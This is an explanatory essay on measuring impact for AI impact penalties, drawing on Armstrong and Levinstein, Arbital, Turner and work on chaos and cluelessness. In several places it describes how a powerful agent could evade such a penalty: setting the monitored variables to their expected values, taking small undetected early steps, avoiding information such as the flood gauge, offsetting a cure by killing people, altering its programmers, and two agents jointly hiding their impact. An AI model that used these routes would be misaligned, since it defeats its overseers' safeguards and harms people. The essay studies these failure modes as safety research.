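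## Can impact be measured as the amount of physical change?

USGS can estimate the harm an earthquake will do because it has records of deaths in past earthquakes. The designer of an artificial agent has no such records for most of what the agent might do, but may still need to put a number on the agent's impact.

An agent of this kind chooses whatever actions bring it the most reward, so rewarding only success at the task can have drastic results. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that a very powerful agent with the goal of filtering spam could achieve it by shutting down the internet. The designer could forbid particular side effects, but the list would have to grow as the agent became able to do more. They propose an *impact penalty* instead, which is an amount subtracted from the agent's reward in proportion to the measured impact of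 what it does:

U = u − μR

Here *u* is how well the agent does its task, *R* is its impact, and μ is the weight given to impact. The agent tries to maximize *U*. Armstrong and Levinstein cap *u* but not *R*, so that success at the task can't make up for unlimited impact.

To define *R*, the designer needs a baseline and a *distance measure*, a rule that gives a number for how different two states are. Armstrong and Levinstein use as their baseline the world in which nobody successfully switched the agent on. A physical distance is attractive because it seems to need no list of what people value. *Low impact*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains the hope that "have fewer side effects" is a simple idea at heart, while a list of bad effects would be long and easy to get wrong.

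### Sand grains and a switch

The simplest way to measure distance from the baseline is to count the variables that differ from it. Suppose a state consists of the positions of 1,000 grains of sand and one switch that launches missiles. Moving every grain scores 1,000, and flipping the switch scores 1.

An agent with this penalty would behave very badly. Suppose it gets a reward of 20 for fetching a ball, and μ is 0.01. It can walk across the beach and disturb every grain, or take a shortcut through the control room and knock the switch.

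- Across the beach: 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 10
- Through the control room: 20 − 0.01 × 1 = 19.99

The agent goes through the control room. Increasing the penalty weight μ makes this worse, because above 0.02 the agent prefers doing nothing to crossing the beach, but it still flips the switch until μ reaches 20.

The designer can fix the order by giving the switch more weight:

distance = number of grains moved + *k* × (1 if the switch has flipped, otherwise 0)

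The switch counts for more than the sand only if *k* is above 1,000. Like a grain of sand, the switch is a small piece of matter that has moved a short way, so its physical properties don't justify that weight. The designer chooses the weight because of what missiles do to people. The weight needed also depends on how finely the designer describes the beach. If the list included a million grains, *k* would have to be above a million.

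Scoring a change by the largest difference in any one variable, instead of the total, makes the shuffled beach and the flipped switch equal at 1. Arbital considers a more thorough measure, which adds up how far each atom is expected to be from the average position it would have had if the agent had done nothing. Counting the affected atoms instead would be useless, because every action affects all of them. Even a twitching thumb has a tiny gravitational effect on atoms on the other side of the galaxy.

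### Counting the burnt cities

A defender of the physical standard can again count everything that follows as part of the change, including the burnt cities. The switch then scores far higher than the sand, even without being given any special weight. This is a good reply, and it also works for the single infected traveller and the balanced rock.

If we measure impact by the amount of matter changed, moving a dead star slightly has more impact than a human death. This is true even if we count everything the person would have built or moved in a long life, because a star like the Sun has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms.

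The mistake matters even if no agent can move stars, because it also occurs with the Earth. Naiff and Goel describe an argument by Armstrong in which an agent realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably alter the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison.

If we measure physical change as mass multiplied by distance, shifting the Earth by a thousandth of a millimetre is a bigger change than moving every living human body 10,000 kilometres. Human bodies together weigh about 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, so moving them that far scores roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ kilogram-metres. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so its shift scores roughly 6 × 10¹⁸. We could ignore anything that happens after, say, a hundred years, but that choice of cutoff has no basis in physics.

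The standard can also fail within a single factory. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. The plant can make the same product through different reactions, some of which produce toxic waste and others harmless waste such as oxygen. The numbers in this table are invented.

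| Choice | Reward for production | Waste | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic reaction | 100 | 10 kg of poison | 100 − 10μ |
| Harmless reaction | 100 | 1,000 kg of oxygen | 100 − 1,000μ |
| Plant switched off | 0 | None | 0 |

The agent prefers the toxic reaction to the harmless one for any μ above zero, and switches the plant off once μ is above 10, so no penalty of this kind makes it choose the harmless reaction. Counting later physical change may not help either, because a tonne of oxygen spreading through the atmosphere can involve more movement of matter than a few deaths by poisoning. Lindner and colleagues add that the penalty would also discourage unexpected benefits. If the agent found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, it would have a reason not to use it.

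### Billions of chosen variables

Armstrong and Levinstein agree that most atomic differences don't matter, so they propose *coarse-graining*, which treats states as the same when they match on a chosen list of variables. They suggest variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The full list would have millions or billions of variables, as varied as possible, so that an agent could hardly do anything drastic without changing some of them.

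One of their formulas for the penalty is:

R = max over *w* of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |

- *w* is a possible world, and V_w is the list of values that the chosen variables have in it.
- X means that the agent comes on, and ¬X means that it doesn't.
- P(V_w | X) is the probability of that list of values if the agent comes on, and P(V_w | ¬X) is its probability otherwise.
- The vertical bars give the size of the difference, whether the probability rises or falls.
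- "Max" picks out the largest such difference among all possible worlds.

The comparison makes sense only if the agent has some chance of staying off. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending its activation signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which very occasionally blocks the signal. The agent estimates the probabilities itself, so nobody needs to measure the billions of variables.

In the beach example, the list might contain just two variables, the total amount of sand and whether missiles have launched. Shuffling the sand changes neither, so *R* is 0. If a launch has a 0.001 chance of happening without the agent and is certain once the agent flips the switch, flipping it gives an *R* of 0.999. The measure correctly ranks flipping the switch above shuffling the sand, without anyone having to choose a weight of more than 1,000.

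But someone still had to choose the variables on the list. This list combines a thousand grains into one total but gives the missiles their own variable. A list that recorded every grain and left out the missiles would reverse the ranking. Arbital objects more generally that deciding which variables are important is itself a value judgment.

The designer can make this judgment fairly roughly. Naiff and Goel observe that a variable can stand in for others. People may not care about the moon for its own sake, but if it disappeared, many things they do care about would change too. Armstrong and Levinstein don't need precise definitions, so the designer could define the Shanghai closing numbers as whatever signal comes down a particular wire. The designer has to leave out variables tied too closely to the agent, such as its own electricity use, but could include the electricity use of a whole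 county. A broad list would probably register a war or an economic collapse. It might easily miss one person's death unless the designer added a variable for each person, and the designer would add those because people matter.

The formula has a weakness when the list is long. Suppose a million outcomes are equally likely without the agent, and a completely different million are equally likely with it. The two futures have nothing in common, but the probability of each outcome has changed by only a millionth, so *R* is 0.000001. *R* is close to 1 for an agent that steers the world towards one particular outcome, because the probability of that outcome rises from almost nothing to nearly 1. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula only as an example. Adding up all the differences in probability would give a large value for both agents.

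They also consider an agent that becomes powerful enough to control the world. It could set every variable on the list to the value its designers expected and do as it liked with everything else. They reply that well-chosen variables should catch the agent before it starts making sweeping changes. Each extra variable makes evasion harder, because the agent has to satisfy all the constraints at once. Twenty yes-or-no variables distinguish about a million kinds of world, and thirty about a billion.

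This reply is convincing if the agent has to do something conspicuous first, such as taking over factories, but weaker if the decisive early step is small. Copying a file or sending a persuasive message has no immediate effect on the air pressure in Dhaka. The consequences might change variables on the list later, but an agent that expects to restore them all in time will predict no difference, and so no penalty.

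### New physics, frozen weather and cancelled cures

The choice of vocabulary could reverse the ranking of the gravel and the disk, and an agent may change its vocabulary as it learns. Arbital describes an agent whose penalty is the total movement of atoms. If the agent comes to believe that there are no atoms, only quarks, it may calculate that no atoms have moved and that its impact is zero. The designer would need a distance that carries over correctly to any theory the agent might adopt, including theories the designer has never heard of. Naiff and Goel mention that people's judgments of impact change with their beliefs too. Someone who loses their religious faith may stop thinking of private blasphemy as serious.

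Even if the designer solved this, the penalty would give the agent reasons to interfere. The agent is penalized for every difference between the actual world and the baseline, so even an enormous intervention lowers its penalty if it removes more difference than it creates. Arbital's examples include a weather-control system that stops the agent's later actions from disturbing the weather. The agent might also alter its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing, or spread across galaxies to keep everything there as it would otherwise have been.

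Offsetting, as in the marsh example, can also undo results that people wanted. If the agent cures cancer, about ten million fewer people will die each year, putting the world's death rate below the baseline. The agent could bring the rate back up by killing ten million other people. In another of Arbital's examples, an agent paints every car pink and then has a reason to stop people noticing, because their surprise would also be a difference from the baseline.

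Exempting the consequences of the completed task from the penalty, but only the acceptable ones, means judging by value again. Arbital gives the example of pink paint made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves, whose spread would also be a consequence of painting the cars. People would accept drivers noticing the colour but not the machines eating bystanders. Arbital also considers exempting only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. For shutting down a nuclear power station, this could mean allowing a typical release of radioactivity even if the agent could have prevented it.

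Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a cleverer way to allow one large effect. Suppose someone has to aim a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for the Earth. One agent calculates the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical. Each assesses its impact as if the other were off. The laser would then miss, so giving the correct coordinate counts as low impact. Both agents give their correct coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid. The method fails if either agent can detect that the other is on.

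The same kind of reasoning can hide a large effect that nobody wanted. Arbital describes two agents that share a task, each ready to take over all the work if the other stops. Each compares the world with what would happen if it did nothing, finds that the other would do the work anyway, and concludes that its own impact is almost zero.

Tuning the penalty is also difficult. A designer could start with a penalty weight μ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might change nothing and the next might make the agent behave dangerously. There may be no safe setting in between, because news that the agent had done anything at all could influence economic policy or later research.

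A rough measure of size could still help decide what people should check. Arbital suggests that the agent could list all the large effects of a plan, in order of size, for its operators to approve. USGS similarly uses magnitude to decide which earthquakes need an estimate of deaths. The list would have to reliably include every effect that people would consider large, which a list ordered by displaced mass would not do.

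### One number among billions

In the outside world, the size of a change is often hard to compare with its impact because nobody can list every variable. Researchers can list them all in an artificial neural network, such as a language model, which calculates its text using billions of stored numbers called weights. They can also change one weight while leaving all the others alone.

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that setting a single weight to zero could stop a model from writing meaningful text. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose about a thousandfold, and its accuracy on test questions fell to the level of guessing. One weight was enough in Llama-7B, which has about seven billion. According to *The Super Weight*, Apple's summary of its researchers' work, removing thousands of other unusually large weights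 barely affected the model, even though some were larger than the critical one.

According to Apple, the critical weight produces a very large signal in an early layer, which later layers pass on. This signal makes the model less likely to choose very common words such as "the". Without it, those words become far more probable and crowd out the words that carry meaning.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the test on ten models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026). For five models, they used the critical weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. For the other five, they set the two weights with the largest values to zero. The table shows results for five of the ten models on science questions where guessing scores about 25%.

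| Model | Weights set to zero | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 identified as critical | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 identified as critical | 80.8% | 25.1% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 identified as critical | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 largest | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 largest | 85.9% | 85.8% |

OLMo-7B did worse than its accuracy suggests, since its perplexity rose from about 10 to 42,000. Removing Qwen's largest weights did nothing, even though they were bigger than OLMo-1B's. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that not every language model depends on a few critical weights. Their test doesn't quite establish this, because they searched the last five models only by size and could have missed smaller weights that were critical. But it is good evidence that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

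Changing equal numbers of weights can also have opposite effects. OLMo-1B started at 60.65% accuracy. Further training of 4,096 randomly chosen weights raised this to 64.18%, while training the 4,096 largest weights lowered it to 26.3%. The result for random weights comes from a single run. The comparison also matches only the number of weights, since the two sets may have moved by different amounts.

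Some newer models seem to be less fragile. Many of them are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a few of their parts, called experts, for each piece of text. In a small informal test described in a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) took several such models and removed the weights most likely to be critical. Most could still write coherently, but Qwen3-MoE could not after losing three weights. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal in many openly available models of this kind.

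Someone who measures impact by physical change can answer the single-weight example in the same way as the launch-switch example. Setting the weight to zero alters signals throughout the network, so the total physical change is large if we count everything that follows.

### Equal distances between pictures

Two changes to a picture can be exactly the same size and still have very different effects on it, which makes pictures a harder case for anyone who defends measuring impact by physical change. A computer stores an image as a list of brightness values, so the size of a change is easy to calculate as the distance between the original image and the altered one. One common formula squares the change in each value, adds the squares and takes the square root.

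In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made two altered versions of a photograph of a goldfinch, each changed by the same amount according to this formula. One had a pineapple in place of the bird, and the other had random changes across the whole image that were too faint for people to see.

Most of the experiments used small images of handwritten digits. Changing 20 pixels out of 784 could turn a 3 into a 5. To check that people agreed, 40 volunteers were asked to label a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. On 98 of 100 unaltered digits, everyone gave the same answer. A program had altered another 100 digits, typically by changing about 25 pixels. For 55 of these, at least 70% of the volunteers agreed on a new digit.

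Engineers had tried to make image-recognition programs reliable by training them to give the same answer after any small change, where "small" meant that pixel brightness changed little. One program was mathematically proven to keep its original, correct answer on 87% of test images as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the program's answers matched the volunteers' on only 12% of them. The proof was correct, but many of the changes it covered had turned one digit into another.

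Tramèr and colleagues also prove that no easy formula will solve the problem. They call a distance *aligned* if every image is closer to all images with the same correct label than to any image with a different one. With an aligned distance, anyone could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest image in a labelled collection that included every category. Constructing such a distance is therefore at least as hard as learning to label the images perfectly.

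The proof is about labels, but a similar argument applies to impact. Suppose that, under some distance measure, every unimportant change were closer to the baseline than every important one. A single cut-off would then separate the two, so whoever built the measure would already have had to work out which changes are important.

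## Does an effect that nobody could foresee count as impact?

The measures of impact discussed so far compare what follows an action with a baseline. A few weeks after almost any action, the weather may be quite different from what it would otherwise have been. By these measures, a sneeze could change more of the world than most engineering projects do, even though nobody could predict what the change would be.

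### How small errors grow

In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was running a simple weather model on a computer. According to Campbell (2025) in National Geographic, he repeated a run with one value rounded from .506127 to .506, a change of about one part in 4,000, and got a dramatically different forecast.

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, showed how this can happen in a system with no randomness. He studied three equations for a fluid heated from below, and a much simpler rule that behaves similarly. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 if it is less than a half. If the number is more than a half, the rule doubles it and subtracts the result from 2. The rule is then applied repeatedly, each time to the previous result. Here is what it does to two numbers that start 0.001 apart.

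| Step | First number | Second number | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.392 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.800 | 0.864 | 0.064 |
| 9 | 0.400 | 0.912 | 0.512 |

The gap doubles at every step until it is about as large as the numbers themselves. When time runs continuously instead of in steps, the usual approximation for a small error is:

error after time *t* ≈ initial error × e^(λt)

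Here λ is the growth rate, called the Lyapunov exponent, and the doubling time is 0.693 / λ. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) puts λ for atmospheric models at roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per day, so errors double every two or three days.

Suppose a forecast's error doubles every 2.5 days and its starting temperatures are wrong by 0.1 degrees. After five doublings, or 12.5 days, the error is 3.2 degrees. Halving the initial error would delay reaching 3.2 degrees by only 2.5 days. Making the initial error ten times smaller would delay it by 8.3 days, since a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings.

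Even this is too hopeful, because small features change faster than large ones. In *Predictability*, his talk on whether a butterfly in Brazil can set off a tornado in Texas, Lorenz (1972) said that errors in the positions of individual clouds double in hours or less. He also thought, with less confidence, that these errors disturb the larger pattern after a day or so. If an error takes four days to spread from the second-largest structures to the largest, two days at the step below that, one day at the next, and so on down, the total is 4 + 2 + 1 + …, which never exceeds eight days however small the first error was. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) uses such a sum to argue that the largest structures in a turbulent fluid are predictable only for a limited time.

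### How far ahead can anyone predict the weather?

In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2018), Zhang, Sun and colleagues put the range of useful day-to-day forecasts at about ten days, up from seven days thirty years earlier. They ran one of the best forecasting models repeatedly from starting conditions that differed by only a tenth of the present uncertainty. In one set of runs, the forecasts for 15 days later had almost nothing in common. Northern Europe was unusually cold that day, but one run forecast slightly warm weather there and extreme cold over most of the United States. Zhang and colleagues concluded that making the initial uncertainty ten times smaller would extend the range of useful forecasts by up to five days, less than the 8.3 days in the simple calculation.

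This limit of about two weeks is still in dispute. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) got some skill out to 33 days from GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. But they adjusted the starting conditions until the forecast matched the weather that had followed, which a forecaster can't do. Their result shows that good starting conditions exist but leaves open whether anyone could find them in time.

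Machine-learning models may also be unsuited to answering this question. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that such models lack the very fast growth of tiny errors seen in physics-based models. They attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast features. When they ran a version of one model that advanced in steps of an hour instead of a day, this kind of growth appeared and the useful range fell from 9.3 days to 2. If GraphCast resembles the models they tested, the 33-day figure may reflect GraphCast's limitations more than the atmosphere's predictability.

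For judging impact, it makes little difference whether the limit on weather forecasts is two weeks or five, because next year's weather depends on details that nobody will ever measure.

### Why a butterfly is not a trigger

A butterfly that sets off a tornado seems to be a trigger, like opening a sluice to start a saw, because the tornado's energy was already in the atmosphere. But a person who opens the sluice knows that the saw will start, whereas nobody could work out which flap would set off a tornado, so nobody could use a butterfly to make one.

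Lorenz also pointed out that if one flap can cause a tornado, so can every other flap by any butterfly, and so can anything people do. He added that a flap can just as well prevent a tornado. People who repeat his title tend to leave out both points. He proposed that tiny disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur over the years, and at most change their order.

Edward Lorenz did not claim to know that the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Brazil and Texas are in opposite hemispheres, and he thought a disturbance might be unable to cross the equator. Nobody can check by experiment either, because once we disturb the atmosphere, we can never find out what it would have done if we had left it alone.

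### If every act is enormous

The weather also affects who is born. Suppose a shower delays a train and a couple get home twenty minutes late. If they conceive a child that night, it will almost certainly come from a different sperm than if the train had been on time, and so be a different person. That child will delay other people in turn. After enough generations, presumably everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed if the shower had come an hour later.

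If impact means the total difference an act makes, a sneeze and a declaration of war both have an enormous impact, and it isn't obvious that the war has more. Impact penalties have the same problem. A chaotic atmosphere amplifies the effects of small actions, so they score high even under a penalty designed to score them low by measuring how far atoms move instead of counting how many are affected. If every option gets the same 10,000-point penalty, the penalty doesn't affect which one the agent chooses.

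Arbital points out that a penalty on impact could fail late and without warning. An agent with a crude picture of the world may believe that most of its actions affect only a few things, and so behave well throughout training. The penalty would stop restraining it once it learned enough physics to see that everything it does affects everything later.

### The breakfast and the election

Armstrong and Levinstein give an example in which the large effect is easy to trace. On the morning of a very close election, an artificial agent makes breakfast for a capricious voter. It serves apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason he votes for Alice instead of Bob, which decides the election in her favor.

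They say the breakfast that swung the close election should still count as low impact, because any number of trifles could have done the same. They propose counting only changes that could be predicted beforehand, so their penalty compares the probabilities of outcomes with the agent on and with it off. The same comparison works for a single choice, such as what to serve for breakfast.

Suppose that apricots raise the chance of this man voting for Alice from 50% to 60%, and that a million other people each vote by coin toss. The chance that the others tie, so that his vote decides the result, is about 0.0008. The apricots therefore raise Alice's chance of winning by 0.1 × 0.0008, or 8 in 100,000. But if the agent has learned that the others have tied, the apricots raise her chance by ten percentage points, and an agent that chose them for that reason would be interfering in an election.

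This seems the right way to separate the two breakfasts, though it means that an act has no single impact, only an impact relative to what somebody knew. The person choosing what to serve has only the forecast to go on. A historian who later discovers the tie can truthfully say that breakfast decided the election, but is answering a different question, about what difference the breakfast made. The historian can answer only part of that question, since most of the consequences of Alice's victory will still lie in the future.

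### Poison in the reservoir

Counting only foreseeable effects seems to let an agent off too lightly. Arbital asks whether it would be all right to release poison into the environment as long as the agent didn't know who would be hurt. The poison would kill people even if nobody could predict which ones, so the worry is that such a measure reflects the agent's picture of the world rather than the world itself.

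An agent can foresee about how many people it will harm without knowing which ones. Suppose it puts a chemical into a reservoir that supplies a million people, and each of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from it. The expected number of deaths is 100. A measure that tracked each person's chance of survival separately would show no change larger than 0.0001, while one that tracked the probability of anyone in the city dying from the chemical would show a rise from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

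So the reply works as long as somebody has told the agent to look at the number of deaths. It also works under ordinary uncertainty about the chemical. If there is a 1% chance that it will kill 10,000 people and a 99% chance that it is harmless, the expected number of deaths is again 100.

A penalty that counts only foreseeable effects works less well when the agent could have found out what would happen. Suppose an agent controls a valve above a village. The village will flood if the valve is in the wrong position, and a gauge shows which position that is. Until the agent reads the gauge, the chance of a flood is 50% whether the valve is open or shut, so moving the valve makes no predictable difference and incurs no penalty. Once the agent has read the gauge, moving the valve to the wrong position raises the chance of a flood from 0% to 100% and is penalized, so the agent has a reason not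 to read the gauge.

When people fail to consider the consequences of their actions, courts ask what a reasonably careful person would have foreseen. A designer could similarly judge the agent by what it would have expected after a proper investigation, but would then have to decide how much investigation is proper. Iodised salt shows that this is hard to decide. The campaigners wanted to get rid of goitres, and counting only the effects they expected would leave out both the gain in intelligence and the thousands of deaths. It is hard to say how much of either they could have found out in 1924.

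### A storm made on purpose

A measure of impact based on how far air moves would barely distinguish making tea from causing a hurricane, because chaos means that even making tea will eventually move all the air in the atmosphere. Chaos therefore also seems to excuse deliberate harm. Arbital raises the question of why it should matter if an agent causes a hurricane on purpose when the air would have moved anyway.

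Comparing probabilities removes the excuse. The percentages here are invented.

| What the agent does | Air some months later | Chance of a hurricane over the city that week |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The baseline | 1% |
| Makes tea | Almost all in different places | 1% |
| Steers a storm towards the city | Almost all in different places | 95% |

Making tea can change whether a hurricane comes without changing the chance of one. Imagine a thousand fairly tossed coins lying under a cloth, and a hurricane that comes only if the number of heads is even. Turning over any one coin always changes whether the hurricane comes, but someone who can't see under the cloth would put the chance at 50% both before and after. Only a person who had seen every other coin could turn the last one in order to produce a hurricane. Armstrong and Levinstein make a related point in a footnote. When an outcome is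 too chaotic for the agent to predict, the two probabilities are closer together, which helps to separate the agent's accidental effects from its deliberate ones.

### Are we clueless about consequences?

The same puzzle arises in moral philosophy. Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman argued that we have almost no idea what the consequences of our acts are. In his best-known example, a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

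MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, a handout for an ethics course, sets out the argument that acts affecting who comes to exist normally have "massive and inscrutable causal ramification", as do the acts that lead up to them. These acts include many of the most important things people do and a great many trivial ones. On this argument, the foreseeable consequences are only a tiny part of the total, so a theory that tells people to act on all the consequences gives them hardly any guidance.

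The bandit's case is also a problem for a test that Armstrong and Levinstein consider, which is whether anyone could later detect that something had happened. They suggest that a nineteenth-century Londoner with no surviving record probably had very little impact. By that test, the woman in Lenman's story also had little impact, since nobody today could tell whether she had existed.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), answers Lenman by separating simple cases from complex ones. In a simple case, we have no more reason to expect good unforeseen effects from one option than from the other. Helping a stranger with a suitcase might lead, through some chain of delays, to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past. Greaves argues that we may then treat the two possibilities as equally likely, so that they cancel. Say that helping does one unit of foreseeable good, and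 that the unforeseen effects are equally likely to be a million units better or a million units worse. The expected gain is:

1 + 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 1

Helping is still only 50% likely to turn out for the best, which is the part of Lenman's argument that remains disturbing. That doesn't mean there is no reason to help. Someone choosing between two sealed envelopes with unknown contents should take the one with a ten-pound note clipped to the outside.

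Complex cases don't cancel like this, because we have specific reasons to expect large later effects in each direction and no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves thinks the problem is pressing for people who try to identify which charity does the most good. A charity that saves children's lives may also change the size of the population, and there are arguments that this helps later generations and arguments that it harms them. Suppose the charity does 100 units of direct good, and the later effect is either 1,000 units of good, with probability *p*, or 1,000 units of harm. The expected total is 100 + 1,000 × (2*p* − 1), which is positive only if *p* is above 0.45. If the evidence is consistent with any *p* from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected total could be anywhere from −300 to +500.

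*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between the two sorts of case fails, and that cluelessness is therefore a worse problem than Greaves believes. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, thinks that cluelessness is real and that standard decision theory can't handle it, but tries to describe it without the inexact probabilities that Greaves uses.

Others think Lenman's argument proves too much. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares it to scepticism about the external world. Few people stop believing in tables because they can't refute the sceptic, and he thinks cluelessness should trouble a consequentialist no more than scepticism troubles them. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an online essay with the same title as Lenman's article, adds that what matters is a separate question from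 whether we can keep track of it. A participant in *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a forum discussion of a later paper on the subject, observed that similar arguments apply to self-interest, but that he still wouldn't walk into the road without looking.

The man outside the hotel is right about the road, where the foreseeable effects are large and all point the same way. The charity is a harder case, and comparing probabilities won't settle it while people disagree about them. But Greaves's reply and Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal lead to the same conclusion about the sneeze, the butterfly and the breakfast. Anyone choosing an action must judge its impact by what they expect after a reasonable effort to find out, because the total consequences of every option are enormous.

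However, an expected value has to be the expected value of some quantity, and probabilities alone don't supply one. The poison showed up only when the measure included deaths. An agent that steered a hurricane into empty ocean could raise the chance of a storm there from 1% to 95%, just as it did over the city. A measure based only on the change in probability would give both storms the same score.

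## Should impact be judged by value?

A hurricane over a city matters more than one over empty ocean because it harms people. The value standard expresses impact as a difference, either for someone in particular or overall:

impact = value of what happens with the change − value of what would have happened without it

A positive result is a benefit and a negative one is a harm. The size of the result, ignoring its sign, measures how much the change matters.

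If impact is judged by value, turning the launch key scores extremely high because it starts a war that kills huge numbers of people. Lowering everyone's blood pressure by 2 mmHg also scores high because it prevents many strokes and heart attacks. Rearranging the unreachable stars scores zero because it leaves nobody better or worse off.

The second term in the formula, the baseline, can greatly reduce a score. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* separates how much good something does while it lasts, how long it lasts, and how much it depended on someone's choice. Suppose a law does 10 units of good a year for 50 years, but a rival party would have passed the same law five years later. The party that passed it can take credit for only 50 of the 500 units.

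Hughes suggests that people would stop feeling cosmically insignificant if they could steer distant stars to suit their purposes. Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, replies that the word "purposes" brings value into the example. He imagines a device that changes the orbits of planets in faraway galaxies where there is no life and never could be. Its physical effects would be vast, but nobody would have a reason to move the planets one way rather than another. Kahane doubts that using the device would make anyone feel important for long.

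Others accept that value is necessary but think importance also requires far-reaching effects. But Kahane points out that the mayor of New York City is more important than the governor of Alaska, who is responsible for far more land. A wider reach matters only if it affects more things of value. He goes further, saying that Kafka's novels would have been important even if Kafka's friend Max Brod had burned them unread, as Kafka asked. That is harder to accept, since losing a great book seems important mainly because of what readers have missed.

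### Pebbles and an asteroid

The formula doesn't specify whose values to use. *Value Impact*, another of Turner's illustrated essays, explores this with robots called Pebblehoarders, who live on the planet Pebblia and care about collections of pebbles. One day all their pebbles turn into blocks of obsidian, which they consider worthless. The universe now seems empty to a Pebblehoarder. A human might feel sorry for the robots but wouldn't miss the pebbles.

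Turner then describes a planet called Iniron, where someone is torturing humans. People on Earth are horrified, but a Pebblehoarder wouldn't care even if it lived there. In the last example, an asteroid strikes the Earth. The table assumes that Pebblehoarders care about all pebble collections, not only their own.

| Event | Human on Earth | Human on Pebblia | Pebblehoarder on Earth | Pebblehoarder on Pebblia |
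|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pebblia's pebbles turn to obsidian | Matters little | Matters little | Matters | Matters |
| Humans suffer torture on Iniron | Matters | Matters | Matters little | Matters little |
| An asteroid strikes the Earth | Matters | Matters | Matters | Matters little |

The asteroid matters to a Pebblehoarder on Earth because a dead robot can't collect pebbles. Turner therefore divides impact into two parts. *Value impact*, such as the loss of the pebbles, matters only to agents with particular values. *Objective impact* matters to agents in general, whatever their goals. Objective impact is still local. Finding $100 helps someone with almost any goal, but it doesn't affect people elsewhere.

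A commenter on the essay asked where to draw the line, such as when an event matters to half of all possible agents. Turner answered that natural events matter either to very few kinds of agent or to nearly all of them. He thought only contrived events would fall in between, such as switching off every agent whose goal, written in code, begins with a zero.

This seems too quick, because other comments on the same essay describe ordinary events that fall in between. One commenter had won a place on a doctoral programme at Berkeley, which mattered mostly because it let them study a subject they cared about and live near their friends. They compared it to a non-transferable $100 voucher for a video game shop. Even cash is useful only where people accept it, and might buy nothing on Pebblia.

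Objective impact also depends on values, despite its name. An agent that considered every outcome equally good would lose nothing by dying. The asteroid matters to so many agents because it stops them from pursuing their different goals. Turner explains this using *attainable utility*, which is how well an agent could achieve a given goal if it tried.

### Is impact about the state of the world?

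In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), Turner argues that our sense of impact doesn't come directly from the details of the world's state, or at least not primarily. If it did, he reasons, it would either depend on our *ontology*, which is our account of what kinds of thing exist (such as cats, atoms or quarks), or be independent of it. He offers a thought experiment against the first possibility and a memory against the second.

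If our sense of impact depended on our ontology, being confused about what exists should also confuse us about impact. Turner asks readers to imagine that they have no idea what anything consists of but can still go about their day, and that they then receive a $20,000 bonus. He predicts that the bonus would feel as significant as it normally would.

Our sense of impact may depend on what we believe exists, since a crisis in those beliefs seems to disrupt it. Someone who reads a physics textbook may conclude that love can't exist because there are only particles. Such people usually come to accept that valuable things can consist of particles. Turner had been through such a crisis two years earlier, and he remembers being unsure what was a big deal until the crisis was over. He thinks this was because he didn't know whether anything was worth wanting.

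The argument works against the physical standard. When someone stops believing in love, their sense of impact changes, but the distance between two arrangements of atoms stays the same, so that distance can't explain the change.

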